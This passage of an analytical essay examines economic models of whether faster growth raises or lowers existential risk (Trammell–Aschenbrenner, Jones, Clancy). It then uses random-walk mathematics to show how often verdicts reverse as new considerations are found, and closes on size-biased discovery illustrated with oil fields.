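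The safest speed depends on how sharply the transition risk rises with speed. If the risk is proportional to speed, so that doubling the speed raises it to 20%, the safest speed in this example is about 5% below the original speed. If the risk rises with the square root of speed, the safest speed is about 45% above the original. Nobody has measured this relationship for any technology that could end civilisation.

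Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stay on the launch pad for a long time and in space for even longer, but in mid-air it is unstable. Burning just enough fuel to hover might keep it there longer, whereas burning more could get it into space. The comparison is persuasive only if staying where we are is dangerous, and most of that danger has to come from people. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century, which is far too low to justify hurrying.

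### The Trammell–Aschenbrenner model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a world that has no safety policy. The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, and it depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all future time. Instead of adding it up by date, they add it up by level of technology:

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

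Speed is in the denominator, so faster progress reduces the danger faced at every level of technology. This improves the chance of survival if X is finite, and cannot reduce it if X is infinite, because catastrophe is then certain at the original speed. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that all the danger is state risk, and it gives no reason to expect that X is finite.

That reason comes from their second version, in which a planner can give up consumption to make the world safer:

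hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Technology, measured by how much people could consume | Grows 2% a year |
| x | The share of possible consumption that people keep | Chosen by the planner |
| α | How strongly technology raises the hazard | 1 |
| β | How strongly giving up consumption lowers the hazard | 2 |
| γ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 1.5 |
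| δ̄ | A constant that sets the overall level of danger | 0.00012 |

With these values, doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, x halves and the hazard falls by half overall. Technology always adds danger directly in this model, but it also lets people remove more danger than it adds if β is greater than α. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero.

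The planner maximises expected welfare and discounts the future by 2% a year. While the world is poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once the world is rich enough, the planner gives up more and more consumption, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, because pollution is thought to rise and then fall in the same way as countries grow richer.

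Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and welfare approaches a ceiling. As people get richer, giving up some consumption then lowers their welfare less and less, while a catastrophe remains about as bad as ever, so the planner tolerates less and less danger. The main result is that humanity has some chance of surviving forever if γ is above 1 and none otherwise. Economists usually estimate that γ is above 1.

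In the simulation, the present risk is about 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. If technology advanced ten years overnight, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of about 1.1% from the leap itself would cancel this modest gain. The leap would also raise the risk over the following ten years from about 1.1% to 1.3%, because the world would go straight to more dangerous technology. So people who care mostly about the next decade and people who care about the whole future can reach opposite verdicts from the same figures.

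These figures are illustrative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the 0.1% from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics and chose the other values partly to make the danger peak about 25 years from now, so the peak is an assumption rather than a forecast.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that the case for faster growth fails if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with AI. But if the peak consists of state risk, a higher peak strengthens the case, because it is more important to get through a more dangerous period quickly. The commenter makes a better point by asking whether people could spend a larger share of their resources on safety without changing the rate of growth, which would lower the peak.

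Stopping growth altogether is fatal in this model because a constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain over infinite time. But at 0.1% a year the average wait is 1,000 years, and at a lower level of technology it could be much longer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, draws the lesson that people should outrun risk and applies it to executives who delay product launches when markets are unstable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude more narrowly that their result is no argument against regulating risky technology, because much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing about severe regulation sooner. With the values in their simulation, consumption eventually grows by only 0.8% a year, though technology would allow 2%, because people give up the rest to stay safe.

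### Will richer societies buy enough safety?

Carl Shulman's main objection to the 2020 version, which a commenter quotes in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that it treats policy as a single decision by the whole world about how to balance consumption against danger. Countries make these decisions separately, and each has a reason to let the others give up consumption to reduce the danger.

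There is some evidence that people buy more safety as they grow richer. Clancy points out that health's share of research spending has risen, and so has the cost of complying with safety and environmental rules. But people who pay for their own health care get most of the benefit, whereas preventing extinction benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. The trend in health spending is therefore weak evidence about existential risk.

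In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes as his baseline a one-off 1% risk of extinction from AI in about ten years, and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year until then, even if society considers only the people alive now. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best level of spending still averages over 8% of GDP.

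Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly 0.0001% of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably much too low, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and much of the spending that also prevents smaller disasters. But even a thousand times as much would be only 0.1% of world output.

Governments can respond strongly to a danger they can see. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Clancy reports that about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about the disease. He adds that forecasters think a survivable engineered pandemic is much more likely than one that ends humanity, so a survivable one may well come first as a warning, though an AI catastrophe might come without one.

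David Thorstad objected to the 2020 model on different grounds. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thinks the most worrying risks come from technology, whereas Aschenbrenner made them depend on consumption. If he is right, a society could consume less without becoming much safer. The 2024 version partly addresses this by including technology directly in the hazard. But it still relies on the assumption that people can reduce the danger by giving up consumption, and can do so faster than technology adds to it.

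Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which fast growth is disastrous. In it, safeguards divide the danger by four each time the elapsed time doubles, whatever happens to technology. If technology less than doubles over the same period, the total danger stays finite and humanity may survive. If technology more than doubles, the total danger is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry. Their main result requires safeguards to speed up along with everything else, or a government to make up the difference.

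### When AI drives the growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much existential risk people should accept in exchange for growth. In his example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the gains.

An extra year of AI is worthwhile as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six years of average consumption. The growth rate divided by the risk is 10% ÷ 1% = 10, so society should start using AI and continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ:

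| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so society should stop at once whatever the value of γ. Jones made up both risk figures to show how the choice works, and doubling the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the time society should run AI from 40 years to zero.

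Jones agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner that when γ is high, people value safety more as they get richer. They reach different policies because they make different assumptions about what happens when growth stops. In Jones's model, stopping growth removes all further danger, so richer people choose to stop it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the danger continues after growth stops, so richer people choose to continue growth and spend more on safety.

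Jones's answer changes if AI also cures diseases, because it then saves lives as well as raising consumption. Slides by Jones (2025) show that even people with a γ of 3 would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved the death rate. Like Bostrom's 2026 model of people alive today, this is a judgement about whether the risk is worth taking, and it does not make the risk any smaller.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology is equally dangerous however quickly it arrives, so faster progress means more danger per year for fewer years and the same total risk. Without any safety policy, going faster raises the total risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

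A good policy response can raise that threshold. If β and γ are both 2, for example, it rises from 1 to 3 once the planner has started to spend on safety, because one safety measure may protect against several dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases costs the same however many risky experiments are under way, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

If danger comes only from new technology, the safest course is to stop developing it completely, because people then never face the later dangers. But slowing down without stopping can be worse than continuing at the old speed, since people still face every danger and may be exposed for longer. Someone who campaigns for a halt and wins only a slowdown may therefore have increased the risk.

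In their latest revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage that 2PM quotes, this rate can be finite if the yearly danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, because faster growth then increases the transition risk. But the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Their conclusion is therefore weaker than the claim that faster growth is safer. If AI pushes growth to 10% a year or more, that could easily exceed the safest rate, even if today's growth is below it.

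Competition between developers may matter too. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the chance that AGI ends in disaster on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other. Growth that makes AI companies richer could therefore make them more careful or less careful, depending on the state of the race.

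### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy studies the narrower question of whether one more year of science does more good than harm if science will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He leaves out risks from AI, partly because large companies, rather than the universities that most science funding supports, drive AI progress.

He begins with a parent who can delay science by a year. An extra year of science will improve a grandchild's life by about 0.386%, with 0.125% coming from higher income and 0.261% from longer life. It will also expose the child to one more year of danger, and if the child dies, the grandchild will never exist. Since both lives would be lost, the parent should want the extra year only if the added risk of death is below half of 0.386%, or about 0.2%.

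In Clancy's fuller models, the limit is between 0.13% and 0.15% a year. He estimates the actual danger from a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in short-term forecasting) debated existential risks. The superforecasters' forecasts imply extra deaths of about 0.002% a year, and the experts' forecasts imply about 0.04%. Both are well below the limit, so in these models the benefits of science clearly outweigh the danger. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

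The answer can reverse when Clancy adds extinction, because he must then put a value on the rest of the future:

| Forecasters | Yearly risk of extinction | Pausing science is better if the long-run future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | About 19,000 to 91,000 years of today's world |
| Experts | 0.02286% | About 95 to 470 years of today's world |

If the experts are right, anyone who expects civilisation to last another 500 years in something like its present state should therefore want slower science. The two estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of more than 140. By comparison, assuming the danger starts next year instead of in 15 years lowers the limit on yearly deaths only from 0.15% to 0.13%. So most of the disagreement comes from the forecasts that go into the model.

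Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He notes that the participants most worried about AI also put the chance of a natural catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, against 0.01% for the least worried. That looks more like general pessimism than special knowledge, and pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe. This is a good reason to lower the experts' figure but a weaker reason to accept the superforecasters' figure, since a record of forecasting ordinary events is poor evidence of skill with risks of one in 600,000. The tournament also had only 14 biosecurity experts.

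Clancy's result for extinction also depends on the assumption that something outside ordinary science, such as advanced AI, will eventually end the dangerous period, and that faster science will not make it come any sooner. An extra year of science therefore means an extra year of danger. To make up for it, that year would have to reduce the yearly risk of extinction by about 2%. As a guide to what is realistic, Clancy estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary mortality by about 0.26%.

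If science also helps end the dangerous period, faster science may shorten that period instead. The tournament offers some support for this. The experts' forecasts imply that the yearly risk of a major engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% later in the century, though the superforecasters expect almost no fall. Clancy does not know how much of the decline the experts attribute to science.

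### From reversals to parameters

The models turned most of the old reversals into questions about a few quantities:

| Question | Faster growth lowers risk if | Faster growth fails to help, or raises risk, if |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the danger come from? | People face it every year until they reach safer technology | Haste makes new technology more dangerous |
| What brings the danger to an end? | Wealth or science that growth brings sooner | Something that takes the same number of years either way |
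| How much safety can people buy? | Safety spending can outpace the danger that technology adds | Catastrophe is certain at any speed |
| How do governments respond? | They spend much more on safety as they get richer | They leave safety to others |

This is progress, because two people who disagree about growth can now find out which quantity they disagree about. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion has also been fairly stable, gaining qualifications without reversing. In 2020 Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth improves the chance of survival in the long run. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, said that acceleration typically lowers the risk. In the December 2024 version they added exceptions for severe policy failure and danger from acceleration itself, and in the 2025 revision they refer to a safest rate.

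But the quantities that determine whether growth raises or lowers the risk also have the least evidence behind them. One is the elasticity of extinction risk to safety spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01, which in his simplest calculation justifies spending about 1.8% of GDP on safety. If it were 0.1, the same calculation would give about 15%. He calls the lower elasticity plausible but has no measurement of it.

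Growth in general also seems to matter less than the pace of particular technologies. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, ten extra years of progress raise the chance of survival by less than one percentage point, and a small added danger from AI would reverse that. They accept that promoting vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing all research. Someone can support such a policy without knowing whether growth is good or bad. On the present evidence, that is still as hard to tell as Bostrom thought.

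## Random-walk models of discovered considerations

The hardware and growth ladders are too short to show whether reversals die out as people find more considerations. A simple model gives a way to think about longer ones. Suppose that the net value of an action, V, is the sum of the effects of everything that bears on it:

V = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + …

A person finds these considerations one at a time. After n of them, the running total is Sₙ = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ, and its sign is the verdict. Suppose also that each new consideration is equally likely to count for or against the action, whatever the earlier ones were. The total is then a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by chance at each step.

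The random-walk model is a crude way to approach Bostrom's question about how much reason people have to accept the conclusion they stop at. Bostrom did not propose it, and much of the mathematics comes from the study of coin tossing and gambling. The model assumes that considerations are independent, that each is as likely to favour the action as to oppose it, that their effects add up, and that they never run out. All four assumptions are doubtful, but the model shows how many reversals chance alone would produce, and relaxing the assumptions shows which ones matter.

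### Steps of equal size

If every consideration has the same weight, the running total behaves like a gambler's winnings when each toss of a fair coin wins or loses a dollar. Baddour and Redden (2025), in *The Tiring Random Walker*, prove a theorem of Chung and Fuchs which implies that the total will eventually go as far as you like above zero and as far as you like below. The verdict therefore changes infinitely often, though a change may take a very long time to come. Border (2021), in *Simple Random Walk*, shows that the total is certain to return to zero, but that the average wait for the first return is infinite because a few waits are extraordinarily long.

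Flips also become rarer. Around the hundredth consideration, about 2% of steps flip the verdict, and around the ten-thousandth only 0.2% do. The number of flips grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a walk 100 times as long has about ten times as many flips.

Feller (1957) shows in *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications* that, for a walk with an odd number of steps, the chance of exactly r flips is twice the chance that the walk ends at 2r + 1. After 10,000 steps, the walk is on average about 80 steps from zero, so the expected number of flips is a little under half of that, or about 39. But the most likely number of flips is zero, because the walk is more likely to end at 1 than at any larger odd number.

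Zero is the most likely number of flips, but its probability is only 1.6% because the probability is spread across many possible counts. Exactly ten flips has a probability of 1.56%, and exactly 30 has 1.30%. Half of all such walks have fewer than about 34 flips, and about one in six have ten or fewer.

Feller shows that in a long coin-tossing game, the least likely outcome is that each player leads for half the time, although most people expect roughly that split and frequent changes of lead. In one long game out of five, the same player leads for at least 97.6% of the time, and in one out of ten, for at least 99.4%. This result is called the arcsine law. A related law about the last tie implies that, whatever the length of the game, there is an even chance that the players are never level in the second half.

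A verdict that has held for a long time may have done so by chance. If 20 considerations of equal weight are pure noise, the verdict still has a 35% chance of never reversing.

Feller illustrates this with a computer simulation of 10,000 tosses, in which the lead changed 78 times, far fewer than even trained statisticians had expected. He then read the same tosses in reverse order, and the lead changed only eight times, with one side ahead for 9,930 of the 10,000 steps. Both orders end at the same total. If the tosses were considerations, one person could see an endless ladder and another could think the question had been settled almost from the start, only because they found the same considerations in a different order.

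Reversals also tend to come in bursts. Just after a reversal, the total is close to zero, so a small step can reverse the verdict again. In this model, a run of reversals is therefore a sign that the considerations found so far nearly cancel out.

Reversals can keep getting rarer without the verdict ever settling. *Changes of Sign of Sums of Random Variables* (Erdos and Hunt, 1953) uses a simple fact that explains why. Suppose someone has counted 100 considerations and then finds another 100 of the same kind. The second hundred have a 50% chance of outweighing the first and, independently, a 50% chance of pointing the other way, so the verdict after 200 has a 25% chance of differing from the verdict after 100. The same is true of any doubling, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from a million to two million.

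This holds for any symmetric distribution of step sizes, apart from a correction for exact ties, as long as later considerations come from the same distribution as earlier ones. It is a case of persistent sign uncertainty, in which further considerations have a substantial chance of reversing the verdict however many have already been counted. Each new consideration is less and less likely to reverse the verdict, but doubling the number of considerations remains as likely to reverse it as before.

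### Steps that shrink

The picture changes if later considerations are smaller. Suppose their sizes are fixed in advance and only their directions are random. By a theorem of Rademacher, which Baddour and Redden prove, the running total then settles exactly when the sum of the squared step sizes is finite. (It settles with probability 1, which allows for freak sequences such as a coin that lands heads forever.)

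The step sizes are squared because steps in random directions partly cancel. A hundred steps of size 1 could move the total 100 units from its start, but they typically move it about 10. In general, the average squared distance equals the sum of the squared step sizes. The table uses the square root of that sum as the typical movement.

| Size of the nth step | Sum of the squares | Does the total settle? | Typical movement from steps 101–200 | Typical movement from steps 10,001–20,000 |
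|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | About 1.64 | Yes | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 1/√n | Infinite | No | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | Infinite | No | 10 | 100 |

The total can therefore fail to settle even if considerations shrink towards nothing. If the nth consideration has size 1/√n, the ten-thousandth is a hundredth as large as the first, but each doubling of the number of considerations still moves the total by about 0.83. If the size is 1/n, the total settles, even though the steps would add up to infinity if they all pointed the same way.

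If the total settles at any value other than zero, the verdict can flip only finitely many times. For example, a total that settles at 0.3 eventually stays within 0.1 of that value, and from then on it cannot reach zero. The earlier made-up sequence settled at zero and kept flipping forever, but when the directions are random and the steps never stop, the probability of settling at exactly zero is zero.

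When the flips are certain to end, Kolmogorov's inequality, which Baddour and Redden also prove, bounds the chance that another is still to come. The chance that the total will ever move at least a given distance from its current value is at most the sum of the squares of the remaining step sizes, divided by the square of that distance. With sizes of 1/n, the squares of all the steps after the hundredth add up to about 0.01. If the total is then 0.5, the chance that it will ever change sign is at most 0.01 ÷ 0.25, or 4%. With sizes of 1/√n, the remaining sum is always infinite, and another flip is certain however large the total has become.

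The sign settles most quickly when each step is a fixed fraction of the one before. Let the sizes be r, r², r³ and so on, with r less than 1. The later steps add up to at most r²/(1 − r), which is less than r when r is below ½. In that case the first consideration permanently determines the sign, even if every later one opposes it.

For example, if r is ⅓, the first consideration has size ⅓ and all the others together come to at most ⅙, so the total ends up at least ⅙ away from zero. Baddour and Redden note that the possible final totals in such cases form a Cantor set, a set of points with gaps at every scale. The widest gap is around zero. If r is ½, the gap closes and the final total is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1.

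If r is above ½, a later reversal is possible, but it may take several considerations. With r = 0.6, the sizes are 0.6, 0.36, 0.216, 0.1296 and so on. If the second and third considerations both oppose the first, the total is still positive, at 0.024. The verdict can first flip at the fourth consideration, and only if all three later considerations oppose the first, which has a probability of one in eight.

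Given these results, the most important unknown in the model is how quickly successive considerations shrink. Whether people find the largest ones first is an empirical question.

### One very large consideration

A distribution has heavy tails if extremely large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If the sizes of considerations follow such a distribution, one late consideration can outweigh everything before it. The theorem about squared step sizes does not help here, because someone who has seen only modest considerations cannot tell whether the sizes are shrinking or a very large one has yet to appear.

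Heavy tails can produce far fewer flips than light tails. Siegmund-Schultze and von Weizsäcker (2004), in *Level Crossing Probabilities I*, show that the verdict always flips infinitely often if the walk's steps are independent, symmetric and identically distributed. The chance of a flip at step n is at least about 1/(2n) and at most a constant divided by √n.

They also give an example that comes as close as possible to the lower limit. The step sizes are 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, with suitable probabilities, and they grow so quickly that the largest step so far usually outweighs all the others combined. The verdict then follows the direction of the largest consideration found. The nth consideration has a one-in-n chance of being the largest yet, and half of the time it points the other way from the previous largest, so the chance that it reverses the verdict is 1/(2n). Erdos and Hunt had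 already constructed a similar example and shown that, when the distribution is continuous, the number of flips cannot grow more slowly than about half the natural logarithm of n.

The expected number of flips differs a great deal between these cases:

| Step sizes | Expected flips in 100 steps | Expected flips in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3.5 | 39 |
| Drawn from a bell curve | 5.7 | 63 |
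| Extremely heavy-tailed | 2.1 | 4.4 |

But the rare flips in the heavy-tailed case are much more serious. When the steps are equal, a flip takes the total from +1 to −1 by way of zero, so someone who stopped just before it made only a small mistake. With heavy-tailed steps, a flip can turn a large positive total into an even larger negative one. Counting reversals is therefore a poor way to judge how unsettled a question is. The verdict after 1,000 heavy-tailed considerations still has a 25% chance of being different after another 1,000, and the change could be very large.

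Heavy tails also cause sign changes without any new consideration. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, described a computer model for estimating the cost-effectiveness of charitable projects. The user gives a range of values for each uncertain quantity, such as how long humanity will survive or how fast it will spread through space. The program draws 150,000 sets of values from these ranges, calculates what the project achieves with each set, and averages the results.

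When the model allowed for a long future, the average for projects meant to reduce existential risk swung between positive and negative from one run to the next. It settled only after billions of simulations.

Suppose a project makes a difference in one simulation out of 50,000 and backfires in a quarter of those. A run of 150,000 then contains about three simulations that matter. If humanity fills the galaxy in one of the three, that simulation outweighs the other two, and the sign of the average depends on whether the project helped or backfired in it. About a quarter of runs would come out negative, even though the project is the same in every run.

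This is sampling noise. Every run contains the same considerations, and the model implies a single expected value, but the program takes too few draws to estimate its sign reliably. More computing power solves the problem. A new consideration, however, changes the model, and running the old model more times would not reveal it.

Rethink Priorities gives an example of such a change. The program draws each quantity independently, but if projects are more likely to backfire in the futures in which humanity spreads fastest through space, their expected value might be massively negative. Running the original program a trillion times would give a very precise answer that still left out this possibility. Rethink Priorities has since built a later model for comparing causes and funds, so the swings occurred in the 2023 program and may not occur in its current estimates.

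The episode is still a useful warning about thinking in scenarios. A person who imagines a dozen possible futures is also drawing a very small sample. If imagining one more changes their mind, they may have learned only that their sample was too small.

### Considerations that are related to each other

Independence is probably the least realistic of the four assumptions, because considerations about the same action often share premises. In the hardware ladder, for instance, the worries about preparation time and small projects both assume that cheaper chips would let somebody get powerful AI sooner. If that were false, several steps would fail at once.

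Considerations may also tend in one direction. If an action is very good, most of the considerations about it will probably turn out favourable. Mathematicians call this tendency drift, and by the Chung–Fuchs theorem any steady drift makes the sign settle eventually, provided that the steps vary by a limited amount. If each step has size 1 and is favourable with probability p, which is more than ½, Border gives the chance that a total now at m ever returns to zero as ((1 − p)/p)^m.

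With p = 0.6, a total of 5 has a 13% chance of ever returning to zero, and a total of 10 has less than a 2% chance. With p = 0.51, a total of 10 has a 67% chance. The chance falls to 2% when the total reaches about 100, which takes around 5,000 considerations on average. So a weak drift guarantees that the verdict will eventually settle, but this may take longer than a lifetime.

A coherent reasoner who knew the direction of the drift would already have included it in their estimate of the action's value, but people usually don't know it in advance. Before they start, each consideration may be equally likely to point either way, as the model assumes. After 15 of the first 20 have been favourable, they have some reason to expect the twenty-first to be favourable too. The considerations are symmetric at the outset but not independent, and the verdict can settle where the simple model would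 predict endless reversals.

The way people search can make a verdict reverse more often than it would if considerations turned up in random order. Someone who has just reached a conclusion may look for objections to it, and someone who has accepted an objection may look for replies, so the next consideration they find is more likely to oppose the current verdict than to support it. This is often a sensible way to look for mistakes, but a person who forgets how they searched will think the question is less settled than it is.

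### Considerations that do not add up

In the additive model, only a large step can reverse the verdict once the running total is large. This no longer holds when a new consideration multiplies or cancels the earlier effects.

Bostrom's voting ladder, for example, is closer to a product than a sum. The value of a vote is the chance that it decides the election, multiplied by what is at stake and by how reliably the voter picks the better candidate, minus the cost of voting.

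Say that voting costs $20 worth of time, the chance of deciding the election is one in five million, and the better candidate would be worth $500 million to the country. (All these figures are made up.) The early rungs then go as follows:

| What the person takes into account | Estimated net value of voting |
|---|---|
| One vote almost never matters | About −$20 |
| The stakes are $500 million | $100 − $20 = +$80 |
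| Voters do no better than chance at picking the better candidate | $0 − $20 = −$20 |
| This voter picks the better candidate 70% of the time | $40 − $20 = +$20 |
| This voter is overconfident and does no better than chance | $0 − $20 = −$20 |

The $40 comes from multiplying $100 by 0.7 − 0.3, since a wrong vote does as much harm as a right one does good. The last three rungs all revise the estimate of how often the voter is right. Each estimate replaces the one before it, so the effects do not accumulate as they would in a random walk. The reversals stop once the voter has a good estimate of their own accuracy. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell that the dispute was about one number.

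Some considerations multiply the running total by −1. Deciding that farm animals' lives are bad rather than good had this effect in the dispute over eating meat. Such a consideration reverses a total of +1,000 as easily as a total of +1.

A consideration that changes the framework can reverse a verdict no matter how much evidence has accumulated within the old one. If each new consideration has a fixed 1% chance of causing such a reversal, 10,000 considerations will produce about 100 reversals, and they will not become less frequent over time. If the reversals are independent, the verdict settles only if the chance of a reversal falls fast enough that the chances for all considerations have a finite sum. A chance of 1/n² at the nth consideration falls fast enough, but a chance of 1/n does not.

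The loose compass in Bostrom's hiking example is a different problem, because it makes the earlier readings worthless without reversing them. The total goes back to zero, and the next piece of evidence alone decides the direction. If each consideration had a 5% chance of wiping out everything before it, a person would usually be relying on only about the last 20, however long they had been thinking, so their verdict would never settle.

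### When the supply runs out

The infinite sums are a mathematical convenience. A given question may have only a few dozen considerations that matter, and its verdict must then settle once people have found them all. Until they do, whether the verdict could reverse again depends on how far the undiscovered considerations could move the total compared with its present distance from zero.

A verdict can reverse along the way even when the final balance is clear. Border explains this with the ballot theorem. If officials count an election's votes in random order, and the winner gets a votes and the loser b, the chance that the winner leads throughout the count is (a − b)/(a + b). If 20 equally weighty considerations bear on a decision, 13 in favour and seven against, and they arrive in random order, the chance that the favourable side leads throughout is only 6/20, or 30%. In the other 70% of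 possible orders, the running total is at or below zero at some point after the first consideration. Reversals along the way are therefore weak evidence that the complete list of considerations is evenly balanced.

### Why a flip at every rung is unusual

In the ladders in Bostrom's talk, the verdict reverses at every rung. In an additive model, each new consideration must therefore outweigh the net effect of all the earlier ones. It can still be smaller than the one just before it. If a consideration worth −15 takes the total from +10 to −5, the next only has to be worth more than +5 to reverse the verdict again.

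In Bostrom's ladders, each new consideration immediately reverses the verdict, which cannot happen in most of the walks described above. If the steps are equal, the total has to pass through zero on its way from +1 to −1, so the verdict can flip at most once every two steps. If the steps keep shrinking, the second consideration is smaller than the first and cannot reverse the verdict.

If considerations are independent and symmetric, each has an even chance of opposing the current verdict, so the chance of a flip is at most ½, whatever their sizes. The probability of six flips in a row, as in the nanotechnology ladder, is therefore at most (½)⁶, or one in 64. For the nine flips in the ten-step voting ladder, it is at most one in 512. The true chances are lower, because each consideration also has to be large enough to reverse the verdict. In the extremely heavy-tailed case, for example, each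 new consideration has to be the largest so far, and the chance of six flips in a row is about one in 320,000.

One possible explanation is that the considerations are not symmetric. In the earlier example, an estimate of +1 has an 80% chance of dropping to −1 and a 20% chance of rising to +9. If the same pattern applies in reverse whenever the estimate is −1, the chance of six flips in a row is 0.8⁶, or 26%. A coherent person could have such estimates, but they would also have to expect an occasional large consideration that strongly confirms their current verdict, and the ladders in Bostrom's talk contain no such consideration.

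Selective reporting is a simpler explanation. People think about thousands of questions and choose the most striking examples for a talk. If one question in 500 produced nine straight reversals by chance, a speaker could easily find one to use as an illustration.

People also select considerations within a question. A deliberation ladder leaves out anything that merely supports the current verdict. If an equal-step walk of 10,000 considerations flips the verdict 39 times, reporting only the flips produces a ladder in which all 39 considerations reverse the verdict, although more than 99% of the original considerations left it unchanged. This selection is not dishonest in an example meant to illustrate reversals, but it makes the example useless for estimating how common they are.

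The hardware ladder suggests how much this matters. Hardware overhang and the spread of small projects mostly supported the verdict Bostrom had already reached, and the ladder would look much less stable without them. Estimating the chance that the next consideration will flip a verdict requires knowing how many earlier considerations left it unchanged. Bostrom's talk doesn't give that count because he was illustrating a pattern.

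## Are the largest considerations found first?

In the random-walk models, the verdict settles early if considerations shrink quickly, but it may keep reversing if large ones keep turning up. Whether a person's verdict settles early therefore depends on the order in which they find the considerations. Suppose four considerations have sizes 8, 4, 2 and 1. The 8 outweighs the other three combined, so the verdict is final once a person has counted it, and someone who finds it first never has to change their mind. If each consideration is equally likely to point either way, someone who finds the 8 last has an even chance of reversing the verdict they reached from the other three.

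### Size-biased discovery

Discovery is size-biased if larger items tend to turn up earlier. In the simplest version, each missing item's chance of being found next is proportional to its size. The four sizes above add up to 15, so the 8 comes first with probability 8/15, or 53%. If it does, the remaining sizes add up to 7, so the 4 comes next with probability 4/7. The chance of finding all four from largest to smallest is 8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3, or about 20%, compared with 4% if the order is random.

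Petroleum geologists also use a version in which the chance is proportional to size raised to some power. The choice of power makes a large difference:

| The chance of finding an item next is proportional to | Chance that the 8 comes first | Chance that the 8 comes last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ size (large items are harder to find) | 7% | 60% |
| Nothing (the order is random) | 25% | 25% |
| The square root of size | 39% | 10% |
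| Size | 53% | 2.5% |
| Size squared | 75% | 0.1% |

Even with size-biased discovery, the first consideration found may be small if small ones are common. If there is one consideration of size 8 and a hundred of size 1, the large one is found first only 7% of the time. On average it is found twelfth, which is still much earlier than its average position of fifty-first in a random order.

### Oil fields, asteroids and mammals

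Researchers have studied size-biased discovery most closely in the oil industry. Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt (1975), in *A Probabilistic Model of Oil and Gas Discovery*, modeled exploration within one geological zone, and in their model the average discovery gets smaller as explorers use up the stock. *Observed oil and gas field size distributions* (1988), a US Geological Survey paper on the waters off Texas, cites strong evidence that explorers find larger fields earlier than they would by random sampling. It adds that low prices keep companies from developing and reporting some small fields, so many are missing from the record. Deliberation ladders similarly leave out considerations too small to change the verdict.

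Oil is also very unevenly distributed across fields. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Global oil, gas fields, sizes tallied, analyzed*, the 370 largest known fields held 74% of the world's discovered oil, while the 39,833 fields below the "major" class held about 6%. If considerations varied in importance as much as oil fields vary in size, a handful would decide almost every question.

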